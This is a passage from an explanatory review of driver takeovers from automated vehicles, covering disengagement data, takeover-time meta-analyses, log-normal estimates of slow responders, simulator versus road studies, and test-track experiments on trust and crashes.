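California's disengagement reports are far more numerous, but they cannot show what share of takeovers follow a problem, because they leave out takeovers made for convenience. Companies that test automated vehicles there must report disengagements to the state. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 160,000 since 2014 and defines a disengagement as a case in which a person has to intervene because of a technical malfunction or for safety.

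Companies have not applied such a definition consistently either. In figures compiled by the technology site CloudTweaks (2017), Bosch had a disengagement every 1.5 miles and Google had one every 1,244 miles. Bosch gave "planned technology tests" as a common cause, so the gap partly reflects what each company was testing. The figures are about a decade old and come from prototypes.

The link between disengagements and accidents is no clearer. Xu and colleagues cite research that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. At that rate, 160,000 disengagements would mean about 900 accidents, but they mention only "over 100" accident reports, so the figures probably come from different datasets. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, by the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, describes a University of Virginia analysis of 770 disengagements and 124 accidents,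 which found that disengagements do not generally lead to accidents.

Remote driving offers a comparison in which one person takes over from another. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars around Las Vegas by video from a control station, with a safety driver in the car. Over 14,292 km, the safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about once every 78 km. In 38 per cent of these cases the trainee had not reacted in time to another road user or an obstacle. In 22 per cent the car was leaving its lane, and in 19 per cent the trainee braked too late for a sign or signal. Interventions became much rarer over a trainee's first 400 km.

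All these interventions followed a mistake only because Hans and Adamy excluded those caused by technical faults or other people's driving. They also could not say whether the interventions had been necessary. A safety driver who waits to see whether a mistake is dangerous may act too late, so a good one will sometimes step in when nothing would have happened. An attentive driver in a Level 2 car will do the same, so some unnecessary takeovers are a sign of good supervision.

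### If only forced takeovers count

The road data support an objection to Bainbridge. Most takeovers are routine, so her first premise, that a takeover usually means something is wrong, is false. Her argument therefore cannot show that takeovers need unusual skill.

A natural reply is that her argument concerns forced takeovers, in which the operator has to step in. It does not cover a driver who speeds up on a straight road because the car feels slow. Leaving out voluntary takeovers excludes the largest group in the study by Schwager and colleagues. It also excludes many of the planned lane changes in ADAS-TO, although a turn or an exit that the automation cannot manage is still forced.

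But forced takeovers can be routine too. In Schwager and colleagues' study, drivers who took over because the system could not handle the traffic were mostly giving way at junctions or stopping at red lights. They had to act because the system would have driven on, but nothing had gone wrong. If forced takeovers consist of these traffic cases and the system's errors, they make up 40 per cent of all interventions, and less than a third of them involve errors. So for this system, the strong reading fails even for forced takeovers.

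Someone defending Bainbridge could narrow the premise again, to takeovers that follow a fault or an unexpected hazard, which makes it true by definition. The rest of her argument can still follow, since faults and hazards may well demand unusual skill, but it now applies to a small minority of takeovers and does not show how common those takeovers are.

The danger depends less on the share of takeovers that are abnormal than on how many hard takeovers occur per hour of driving and how often people fail at them. In the invented example, adding planned handovers cut the abnormal share from half to 1 per cent, but there were still 500 abnormal takeovers. A carmaker would be wrong to cite the 1 per cent as proof of safety.

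### What easy takeovers teach

The narrower premise does weaken another part of the argument, the claim that people working under automation get too little practice. With planned handovers, the drivers in the example make about 100 easy takeovers for every abnormal one. Schwager and colleagues' drivers intervened about 20 times on an average commute. Such drivers regularly use the pedals and have to keep following the traffic, unlike an operator who touches the controls only when a plant breaks down.

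However, these drivers practise a fairly narrow set of skills. Somebody who brakes for the same roundabout every morning knows in advance that the system will not handle it, and gets no practice in noticing that the system has missed a vehicle or working out why the car has swerved.

Easy takeovers may also teach drivers to expect easy ones. In the example with planned handovers, a driver who assumes that a takeover is routine will be right about 99 times in 100. The assumption is reasonable, but it could delay the driver's response when something is wrong. The risk is probably greatest when the car gives the same signal for a motorway exit as for a failed sensor. Drivers who choose to take over don't depend on that signal, because they already know why they are taking over.

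Some evidence suggests that drivers relax as they get used to automation. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT followed ten drivers of a Volvo S90 with partial automation. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, after a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. But ten drivers is a small sample, and they may have relaxed because the car drove well rather than because their takeovers were easy. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same automation, with easy takeovers for one group and varied takeovers for the other, and then exposing both to the same unexpected failure.

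## How long people take to resume control

Researchers have timed drivers' takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, most of them in driving simulators. The average is about three seconds, though this depends on when the researchers started and stopped timing. Even if a car gives ten seconds' notice, the average is a poor guide to whether the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash, will take over in time.

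### Where the clock starts and stops

Many experimenters took the usual thresholds for a driver's first input, 2 degrees of steering or 10 per cent of brake travel, from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues collected the studies and found that other researchers accept any input, wait for the steering wheel to accelerate by a certain amount, or have the driver press a button.

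The same driver can get several different takeover times, depending on which action the researchers count. Suppose a driver grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds, turns it half a degree by 1.8 seconds and passes 2 degrees at 2.6 seconds. A paper could report any of the three as the takeover time. The 2-degree threshold can also make a driver look slow despite being in full control. A driver who swerves around a wreck passes it almost at once, but one who takes over on a straight, empty road may not need to turn the wheel that far for many seconds.

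Measuring from the takeover request can also understate how long drivers had to respond. In one experiment, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so someone who braked one second after it had had four seconds to respond. Zhang and colleagues excluded the experiment for this reason.

On real roads, drivers often get no takeover request from which to measure their response time. Wang and Zhou instead timed drivers' actions relative to the moment the system switched off. Most drivers who braked or steered had begun before that moment, so their takeover times would be negative if measured from the switch-off.

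### What makes takeovers faster or slower

A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of existing studies) by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The longest time to resume control came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry. Drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds, which is among the shortest times. The average of 2.72 seconds combines tasks as different as these, so it depends on how often researchers studied each kind.

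To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, where most other things were equal.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s |
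| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

A handheld device slows people down partly because they have to move their arms back to the controls. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Age made no consistent difference, even though some of the experiments compared people in their early twenties with people around 70. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly even when they could wait.

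Drivers take over faster the second time, which suggests that 2.72 seconds is too low for many real situations. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the driver's first that day. A car owner who faces an urgent request once a year is more like someone taking over for the first time.

Practice seems to help on real roads as well. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) had 20 people drive a car with simulated automation through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*). Drivers got faster at taking over with repetition, even though the takeovers were not urgent.

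### Why people take longer when they have longer

Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Summala's 2000 review of braking, between a driver's ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver five seconds from a crash acts about as fast as they can, but one with 20 seconds may first check the mirrors, put down the phone and adjust the seat. A takeover time measured with a long time budget therefore shows how long the driver chose to take, and the same driver might have been much faster in an emergency.

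Drivers use only a little of the extra time, though. The 2026 journal version of the review by Liang and colleagues includes an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), who tried four time budgets at 60 km/h. Subtracting the average takeover time from each budget gives the average takeover buffer:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Average takeover buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
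| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Increasing the time budget from 3 to 15 seconds added one second to the takeover time and eleven seconds to the buffer. Takeover time stopped increasing once the budget reached 11 seconds. Two other experiments in the same review found that takeover time barely changed or fell slightly when the budget grew by three seconds. A longer warning usually leaves the driver with more time to spare, so a longer takeover time is not a reason to avoid one.

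### A formula for the average

A real takeover combines many factors, but the experiments varied only one or two at a time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to all 520 averages to estimate each factor's effect with the others held constant. The model predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time as a sum of terms.

Take a Level 3 car that gives an audible request while the driver is watching something on a fixed screen. A collision is less than eight seconds away and there is no other traffic to consider. The terms are:

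| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting value, for a Level 2 car with no audible request, no visual task and low urgency | 1.0620 |
| Level 3 or higher | +0.2850 |
| Request includes a sound | −0.2129 |
| Driver is doing a visual task | +0.0975 |
| High urgency | −0.4658 |
| Total | 0.7658 |

A logarithm of 0.7658 corresponds to a time of *e*^0.7658 = 2.15 seconds. If the driver is watching a handheld phone instead, the model adds 0.2310, which raises the logarithm to 0.9968 and the time to 2.71 seconds.

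Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so each factor changes the takeover time by a percentage. The handheld device makes it about 26 per cent longer. That adds 0.56 seconds in this urgent case and 0.89 seconds when urgency is low, where the predicted time without the device is 3.43 seconds.

Both figures are well below the 1.33 seconds in the table of experiments. One reason may be that the driver in this example was already watching a screen. When urgency is low, going from doing nothing to watching a handheld phone raises the predicted time from 3.11 to 4.32 seconds. That increase of 1.2 seconds is close to what the experiments found.

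Level 3 experiments tended to give drivers longer time budgets and more distracting tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Level 3 term reflects a mixture of these. The term therefore does not mean that better automation by itself slows people down.

Even when two studies match on every factor in the model, their average takeover times can differ a lot. The variance between studies is 0.1357 on the logarithmic scale, a standard deviation of about 0.37. A study one standard deviation above the typical one would have takeover times about 45 per cent longer, a bigger difference than the handheld device makes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that driving speed, the loudness of the request and the driver's tiredness may explain some of this variation.

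### How many drivers are too slow

The model predicts the average takeover time for a group, but a carmaker also needs to know how many drivers will miss the deadline. Takeover times are skewed because they can't fall below zero, while some people take several times as long as the average.

A log-normal distribution has this shape. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of their logarithms are then:

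*σ*² = ln(1 + 1.5² ÷ 3²) = 0.223, so *σ* = 0.472

*μ* = ln 3 − *σ*² ÷ 2 = 0.987

The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 0.987) ÷ 0.472 = 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. About 2.1 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about that share of drivers need more than 7 seconds. The table compares this with the share that would be too slow if the times, rather than their logarithms, followed a bell curve.

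| Takeover time longer than | Log-normal | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 7 s | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 0.00015% |

The choice of distribution hardly matters at 5 seconds, but at 10 seconds the log-normal puts the share of drivers who have not yet touched the controls nearly 2,000 times as high. Under the log-normal, the driver would not touch the controls in time in about 270 of 100,000 takeovers with a ten-second budget. Other drivers would touch them with only a fraction of a second left, too late to steer around an obstacle.

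These percentages also depend on the assumed spread. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) in which the standard deviations ranged from about 0.9 to 1.4 seconds. Reducing the standard deviation assumed here from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds would lower the share above 7 seconds from 2.1 to 0.8 per cent, and the share above 10 seconds from 0.3 to 0.05 per cent. A designer who knows only the average therefore cannot estimate even roughly how many drivers will be late.

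Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average takeover times also had more variable times, with a correlation of 0.82. Whatever slows the average driver therefore probably slows the slowest drivers more. But they warned against using their data to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget, because crashes may come from very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. A smooth curve fitted to alert volunteers' times cannot predict how often such cases occur.

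### Drivers who never respond

Some people in these experiments never took over. They have no takeover time, so researchers left them out of the average, which makes the average too low.

Average takeover times can understate how long people need if they include only the drivers who succeeded. Suppose nine drivers take over after three seconds each, and a tenth would have needed twelve seconds but hits the obstacle at seven. The experimenter reports the average for the nine, 3.0 seconds. With enough time for the tenth driver to take over, the average would have been 3.9 seconds.

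This also complicates the finding that people take longer to resume control when they have more time. A short time budget removes slow drivers from the data, so the average falls even if nobody responds faster. In the log-normal distribution above, drivers who respond within seven seconds take 2.88 seconds on average, and those who respond within three seconds take 2.06 seconds.

But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For a three-second budget to lower the average that much, about 41 per cent of drivers would have to miss the deadline, which would be hard for an experimenter to overlook. It also doesn't account for the rise from 2.98 to 3.47 seconds in Wu and colleagues' experiment as the budget went from 7 to 11 seconds. In the invented distribution, so few drivers need more than seven seconds that leaving them out lowers the average by only about a tenth of a second.

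A better way to report such an experiment is to give the percentage of all participants who have responded by the end of each second. This measure includes drivers who never respond, because they keep the percentage below 100.

### Takeovers without a deadline

Most experiments put an obstacle in front of the car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, instead studied how long people take when nothing is wrong, such as when a car is due to leave the motorway. They had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph, once while watching the automation and once while reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the participants received a spoken and visual prompt to take control or hand it back. Eriksson and Stanton told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

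Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the times in detail:

| | Watching the automation | Reading a magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 3.18 s |
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Reading increased the median response time by about a second and a half, and drivers probably spent some of that putting the magazine down. But the slowest response came from a driver who was not reading, so distraction cannot explain all the long delays. A car that gave extra time only to drivers who were looking away would not have given it to this driver. The participants also knew that another request would come within a minute, which somebody who has been on the motorway for an hour would not know.

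These times are not directly comparable with the 2.72 seconds from the meta-analysis. They were measured until the driver pressed a button on a touchscreen in the centre of the car, so they include the time needed to find and reach for it. Drivers could also wait as long as they liked, so someone who took 25.75 seconds might have been able to respond sooner.

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Stanton as arguing that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median. Eriksson added that a lead time of seven seconds, taken from research on emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly in a routine handover. This is a good reason not to use emergency figures for motorway exits, which the car can usually predict minutes ahead.

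The thesis mentions a common product design rule of fitting everybody from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That works for seat height, because a very tall driver is only uncomfortable. But if a car's time budget fitted only the fastest 95 per cent of drivers (5.8 seconds in the log-normal example), one forced takeover in 20 would come too late.

Long delays also occur when automation switches off without a takeover request. Eriksson's thesis describes a 2014 experiment by Merat and colleagues in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the system disengaged. Eriksson suggests that the drivers needed this time to work out why the car had changed mode.

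### What newer reviews add

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no single takeover time applies to all situations. They list 23 factors that affect takeover time and argue that the car should predict it for each driver and adjust the warning to match.

In a newer meta-analysis, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 cars. NRSO, a Greek road-safety observatory, has summarised their work. They estimate that each extra second of time budget lengthens the takeover time by 1.8 per cent. Ten more seconds would then add about 20 per cent, or half a second to a takeover of 2.7 seconds. This fits the finding that drivers leave most of a longer budget unused.

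The meta-analyses seem to conflict on how other traffic affects takeover time. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, takeovers are about 20 per cent slower when drivers have to take other road users into account. Sekadakis and Yannis found that each step up in traffic volume makes takeovers about 11 per cent faster, perhaps because drivers pay more attention in heavy traffic.

The experiment by Körber and colleagues supports Zhang. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. Older drivers' times rose by about as much. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between studies, because studies with heavy traffic may differ from the rest in other ways. However, it comes from one simulator and one kind of emergency, and all the drivers had been in an automated car. Drivers may both watch the road more closely in heavy traffic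 and need longer to find a gap, in which case the result depends on which effect is larger.

The findings on urgency differ more sharply. In Zhang and colleagues' model, takeovers are 37 per cent faster when urgency is high than when it is low, while Sekadakis and Yannis found that urgent requests were associated with takeover times about 37 per cent longer. The studies may have measured different things, since Zhang and colleagues classified urgency mainly by how soon a collision would happen, whereas an "urgent request" could also mean one that sounds urgent. In most experiments that vary the time budget, drivers respond faster when it is shorter, so Zhang and colleagues' result is more plausible for the urgency of the situation itself.

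### Simulators and real cars

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. In a simulator nobody can get hurt, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. They may also be more alert than usual because they know they are being tested.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeover times on the road and in a simulator. The simulator experiment, which set no deadline for taking over, was repeated on two English motorways with 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot and a safety driver in the passenger seat. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 in the simulator. The slowest takeover took 15.4 seconds on the road and 25.75 in the simulator.

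The greater danger of a real motorway may explain the difference, but the controls and the drivers also differed. The Tesla drivers could take over by braking, steering or pushing a lever beside the wheel, instead of finding a button on a touchscreen. Unlike the simulator group, they had also taken extra driver training and used driver-assistance systems before. Eriksson and colleagues think these differences mattered less than the driving environment, because earlier studies of other tasks had found similar gaps between simulator and road.

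Eriksson and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between road and simulator times, but this does not show that a driver who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road. Different people drove in each, so the researchers sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Two lists sorted this way almost always correlate strongly, because the times in both can only go up. The correlation does show that the two distributions have a similar shape, with a few very slow responses in each.

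In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) grouped 36 simulator studies by method and found shorter takeover times and lower crash rates in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality once they allowed for other factors, so the simplicity of the task may matter more than the equipment.

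The shortest times come from companies testing automated cars on public roads. Google reported in 2015 that its professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to a failure across 272 events. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

The response time of about one second in the road data comes from professional test drivers, who are there to watch the car and expect it to fail. It shows how quickly a prepared person can respond, which is useful for judging a Level 2 driver who is paying attention. It is of very little use for judging Level 3, where the driver may be reading.

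### The delay that aircraft designers assume

Aircraft certification also has to allow for pilots' response time. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on approving airliner autopilots sets delays for flight tests in which the autopilot malfunctions. The test pilot waits until an airline pilot could be expected to recognise the problem, then waits again before starting to recover. This second wait is three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second while manoeuvring or on approach, when pilots are judged to be more attentive.

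The pilot's three seconds are close to the average driver's takeover time, but they are measured from a later point. A driver's takeover time includes noticing the request or the hazard, while the pilot's three seconds start only once the pilot has recognized the problem. If a pilot in cruise needs four seconds to notice that the aircraft is slowly rolling, the whole response takes seven seconds.

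Testing with a fixed delay also has the same problem as relying on the average driver, because it does not show how many people would take longer. An aircraft that stays safe when the pilot waits three seconds may not stay safe when the pilot waits eight. Boeing assumed that crews would respond within about four seconds to a related failure on the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal accidents, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. One slow response cannot show how common such delays are. To find out, researchers would have to surprise many ordinary airline pilots with the same malfunction and count those who had not responded after three seconds.

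## Why a fast response can still be a poor one

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, even if that input is a mistake. A driver who swerves into a lorry one second after a takeover request still has a very short takeover time. To respond well, the driver also has to know where the other traffic is, correctly anticipate what the car will do, and steer by the right amount. Drivers can take longer to recover each of these abilities than to get their hands back on the wheel.

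### How researchers score a takeover

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures of how takeovers turn out, and they warn that studies using different ones can reach opposite conclusions. The main measures each leave something out:

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The lowest value after the takeover | Whether the driver had to brake violently to keep it up |
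| Peak braking and steering | The hardest braking, the largest steering angle or the strongest acceleration in any direction | Whether the situation called for a hard response |
| Lane position | How far the car is from the lane centre, and how much this varies | Whether anything was in the next lane |
| Crash rate | The share of drivers who hit something | Near misses |
| Time until control is stable | How long steering or speed takes to settle | How much danger there was in the meantime |

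A late response usually forces a harsh one. If a car travelling at speed *v* would reach a stationary obstacle in *T* seconds, the obstacle is *v* × *T* away. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* needs a distance of *v*² ÷ 2*b* to stop. Setting the two distances equal gives:

braking needed to stop in time = *v* ÷ (2 × *T*)

At 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), a driver with four seconds left has to brake at 4.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but manageable. With two seconds left, the driver has to brake at 8.3 metres per second squared, close to the limit for tyres on a dry road.

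Hard braking also shows why no single measure is enough. It keeps the time to collision from falling further, which improves that score, but it worsens the score for peak braking. Liang and colleagues report that some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as the mark of a good takeover, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. The minimum is also hard to interpret without context. In the ADAS-TO recordings, the time to collision usually kept falling after drivers took over, though most of those cases were mild.

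### Five seconds against seven

*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) gives some reason to think that lateness isn't the whole problem, because drivers with equal time left after their first input may not do equally well. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h, in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. They gave the participants a visually demanding task on a screen and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lane and revealed an accident either five or seven seconds away, and the takeover request came at the same moment. A separate group drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

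| | Drivers analysed | Average peak acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| After automation, 5 s | 15 | 6.81 |
| Manual driving, 5 s | 5 | 2.89 |
| After automation, 7 s | 13 | 5.67 |
| Manual driving, 7 s | 8 | 1.78 |

The acceleration combines braking and sideways force, so it shows how close the tyres came to losing grip. Drivers who had been using automation reached two to three times the values of those who had been driving manually.

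Drivers with the shorter time budget acted sooner. Those who braked did so after an average of 2.06 seconds with the five-second budget and 3.10 seconds with the seven-second one. Gold and colleagues concluded that the faster responses were generally worse, because drivers with five seconds braked more and checked their mirrors less. Some of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they could have moved into the empty middle lane. But the difference in peak acceleration between the two automation groups, 6.81 against 5.67, could easily have been due to chance.

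Comparing the automation group given seven seconds with the manual group given five is more telling. The automation group had more time left when they first acted, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high, so something other than lateness seems to have made their driving rougher. This is only a hint, because one group had 13 drivers and the other had five. Some manual drivers may also have had an unfair advantage from spotting the accident early. One of them acted 3.7 seconds before the car in front moved. Gold and colleagues had removed four people from the automation groups because eye tracking showed that the accident had caught their attention, but they could not screen the manual drivers this way because those drivers wore no eye trackers.

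### Knowing what is in the next lane

Gold and colleagues kept the middle lane empty, so nobody who moved into it could hit anything. Most of the drivers who changed lane after using automation did so without looking over their shoulder. On a real motorway some of them might have hit a car in the blind spot, so the experiment's crash rate understates the danger.

Someone who has been driving by hand has usually seen the traffic behind in the mirrors during the last minute or so. A driver who has been looking at a screen has to build up a picture of the road from scratch while already steering. If that driver does not know whether the next lane is free, braking in the lane first may be the right choice. Gold and colleagues treated heavy use of the brake as a sign that drivers had too little time, and pointed out that it endangers anyone following.

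In the doctoral thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Chalmers University of Technology), Pipkorn (2022) found that drivers on public roads looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 400 metres in that time. Takeover times average about three seconds, so most drivers make their first input long before the 15 seconds are up.

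The takeover request may cause part of this delay. Drivers in Pipkorn's experiments looked at the instrument panel, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals, in an order that varied from person to person. In the test-track versions, the instrument panel displayed a shrinking bar showing the time left, and drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel. Drivers who have to read a message look away from the road just when they need to watch it. Some glances away from the road ahead are useful, though, such as checking the mirror before changing lane.

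### Steering by the right amount

A driver may know exactly where to go and still turn the wheel too far. The sideways force produced by a given steering angle grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a driver who last steered in slow traffic at 70 km/h and takes over at 100 km/h gets about twice the force from the same turn of the wheel. People adjust to this without thinking when they speed up while driving manually, because they feel the steering change as they go. After a stretch of automation, they have to learn how the car responds from their first few movements. Their error resembles that of Bainbridge's operator who opens the valve too far, except that the driver may lack recent feedback rather than skill.

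Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual: Driver behaviour when resuming control*, used a simulator to compare handovers at regular intervals with handovers triggered by how long the driver had been looking away from the road. Measurements of the car and drivers' eyes suggested that people needed about 15 seconds to resume control, close to what Pipkorn found for gaze on real roads.

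A later simulator study, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured drivers in time windows that began every two seconds. The variability of their steering angle changed from one window to the next until the window that began at eight seconds, then levelled off. The experiments the study reviewed gave drivers an average of six seconds' notice, so many drivers probably reached the hazard before their steering had settled. Drivers also stayed tense after their steering had levelled off. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress, was still falling between the windows that began at ten and twelve seconds.

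Neither result proves that the drivers' steering was badly calibrated, because even a skilled driver steers more than usual while avoiding an obstacle. To separate the two explanations, researchers need the same people to steer around the same obstacle after automated driving and after manual driving.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested 17 Volvo employees on a test track. The drivers steered between traffic cones that imitated roadworks, once after driving by hand, once after 4.5 minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes. During automation they played a game on a tablet. The takeover request came about 9 to 11 seconds before they reached the first cone, and 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view. All the drivers switched off the automation well before the cones, and none crashed. They started steering at about the same time as in manual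 driving or earlier, and their speeds and accelerations were only slightly higher.

Even that slight increase may have nothing to do with automation. The manual run always came first, so by the later runs the drivers had practised on the cones and may have felt able to go faster. This practice could also have hidden a loss of steering accuracy. On present evidence, steering takes several seconds to settle after a takeover, but it is not clear how much of this the automation causes.

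### Hitting an object in plain view

Expectation can matter even when a driver is looking at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of these, 76 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes and then came to an object the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one (28 per cent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

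The drivers believed they were using Level 2 automation, but a safety driver in the back seat was helping to create the impression of a nearly perfect system. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the event and analyses the video of all 76 drivers. Each followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The object, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, first came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front hid it from about eight seconds until about three, when that car swerved and the object was 60 metres away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

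All the drivers had received instructions about the limits of the system, and 60 had taken detailed classroom training. The instructions gave objects in the lane as an example of something the driver would have to handle. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got reminders to watch the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and were reminded if they let go for more than five seconds.

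| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Object was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Object was a rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Holding the wheel made no noticeable difference. The drivers who had to hold it started to steer a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.58 seconds before. A driver could reasonably decide to run over a bag, but just as large a share of drivers hit the car.

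Every driver who crashed had reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the object. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at almost the same time, about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, so both groups had noticed something odd. But the low-trust drivers started to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.10 seconds before. Of the drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and a third never put their hands on the wheel.

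Afterwards, 95 per cent of them said they had expected the automation to act. Waiting makes sense for a driver who believes this, because until the moment when braking should begin, a car that will brake looks the same as one that won't. But the longer the driver waits, the harder the car must brake. At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes with three seconds left must decelerate at 3.2 metres per second squared to stop in time. With one second left, the required deceleration is 9.7 metres per second squared, which is about as hard as a car can brake.

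Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay in terms of looming, the growth of an object's image as the car approaches it. People driving by hand act when the object looms faster than they expected, but those who expect the car to brake accept more looming because they predict that it will soon stop growing. They cite a supporting experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019). When the car in front braked and adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond, its users braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

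The evidence on trust is weaker, because drivers rated their trust after the event. Those who had just hit an inflatable car had an obvious reason to say they had expected the automation to deal with it. Trust also cannot fully explain the crashes, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. An earlier analysis of the same drives found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the object at the end, but they may have been following the drive only loosely until then.

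Holding the wheel might well help in a different kind of failure, when the automation suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a study by Llaneras and colleagues (2017) in which drivers coped better with a car drifting out of its lane if the system made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look at the road.

### The same obstacle after a takeover request

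In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), the same research group later repeated the event with automation that issued takeover requests. For 30 minutes, 33 drivers sat in a car that appeared to drive itself, while a hidden driver in the back controlled it. They were free to read or use a phone. The takeover request came either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach an inflatable car, and at least six seconds before the car in front swerved to reveal it. Another 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control and steered for themselves.

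| What drivers were doing | Signal before the swerve | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising Level 2 (the earlier experiments) | None | 76 | 21 |
| Free to do other things | Takeover request at 9 s | 17 | 0 |
| Free to do other things | Takeover request at 18 s | 16 | 0 |
| Steering, with adaptive cruise control | None | 15 | 0 |

Drivers who had been allowed to ignore the road did better than drivers told to watch it. Drivers took about the same time to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation whether the request to take over came early or late. Those with the early request therefore had time to spare and started to brake sooner, in some cases before the object reappeared. Drivers using adaptive cruise control responded later than those with the early request but slightly earlier than those with the late one.

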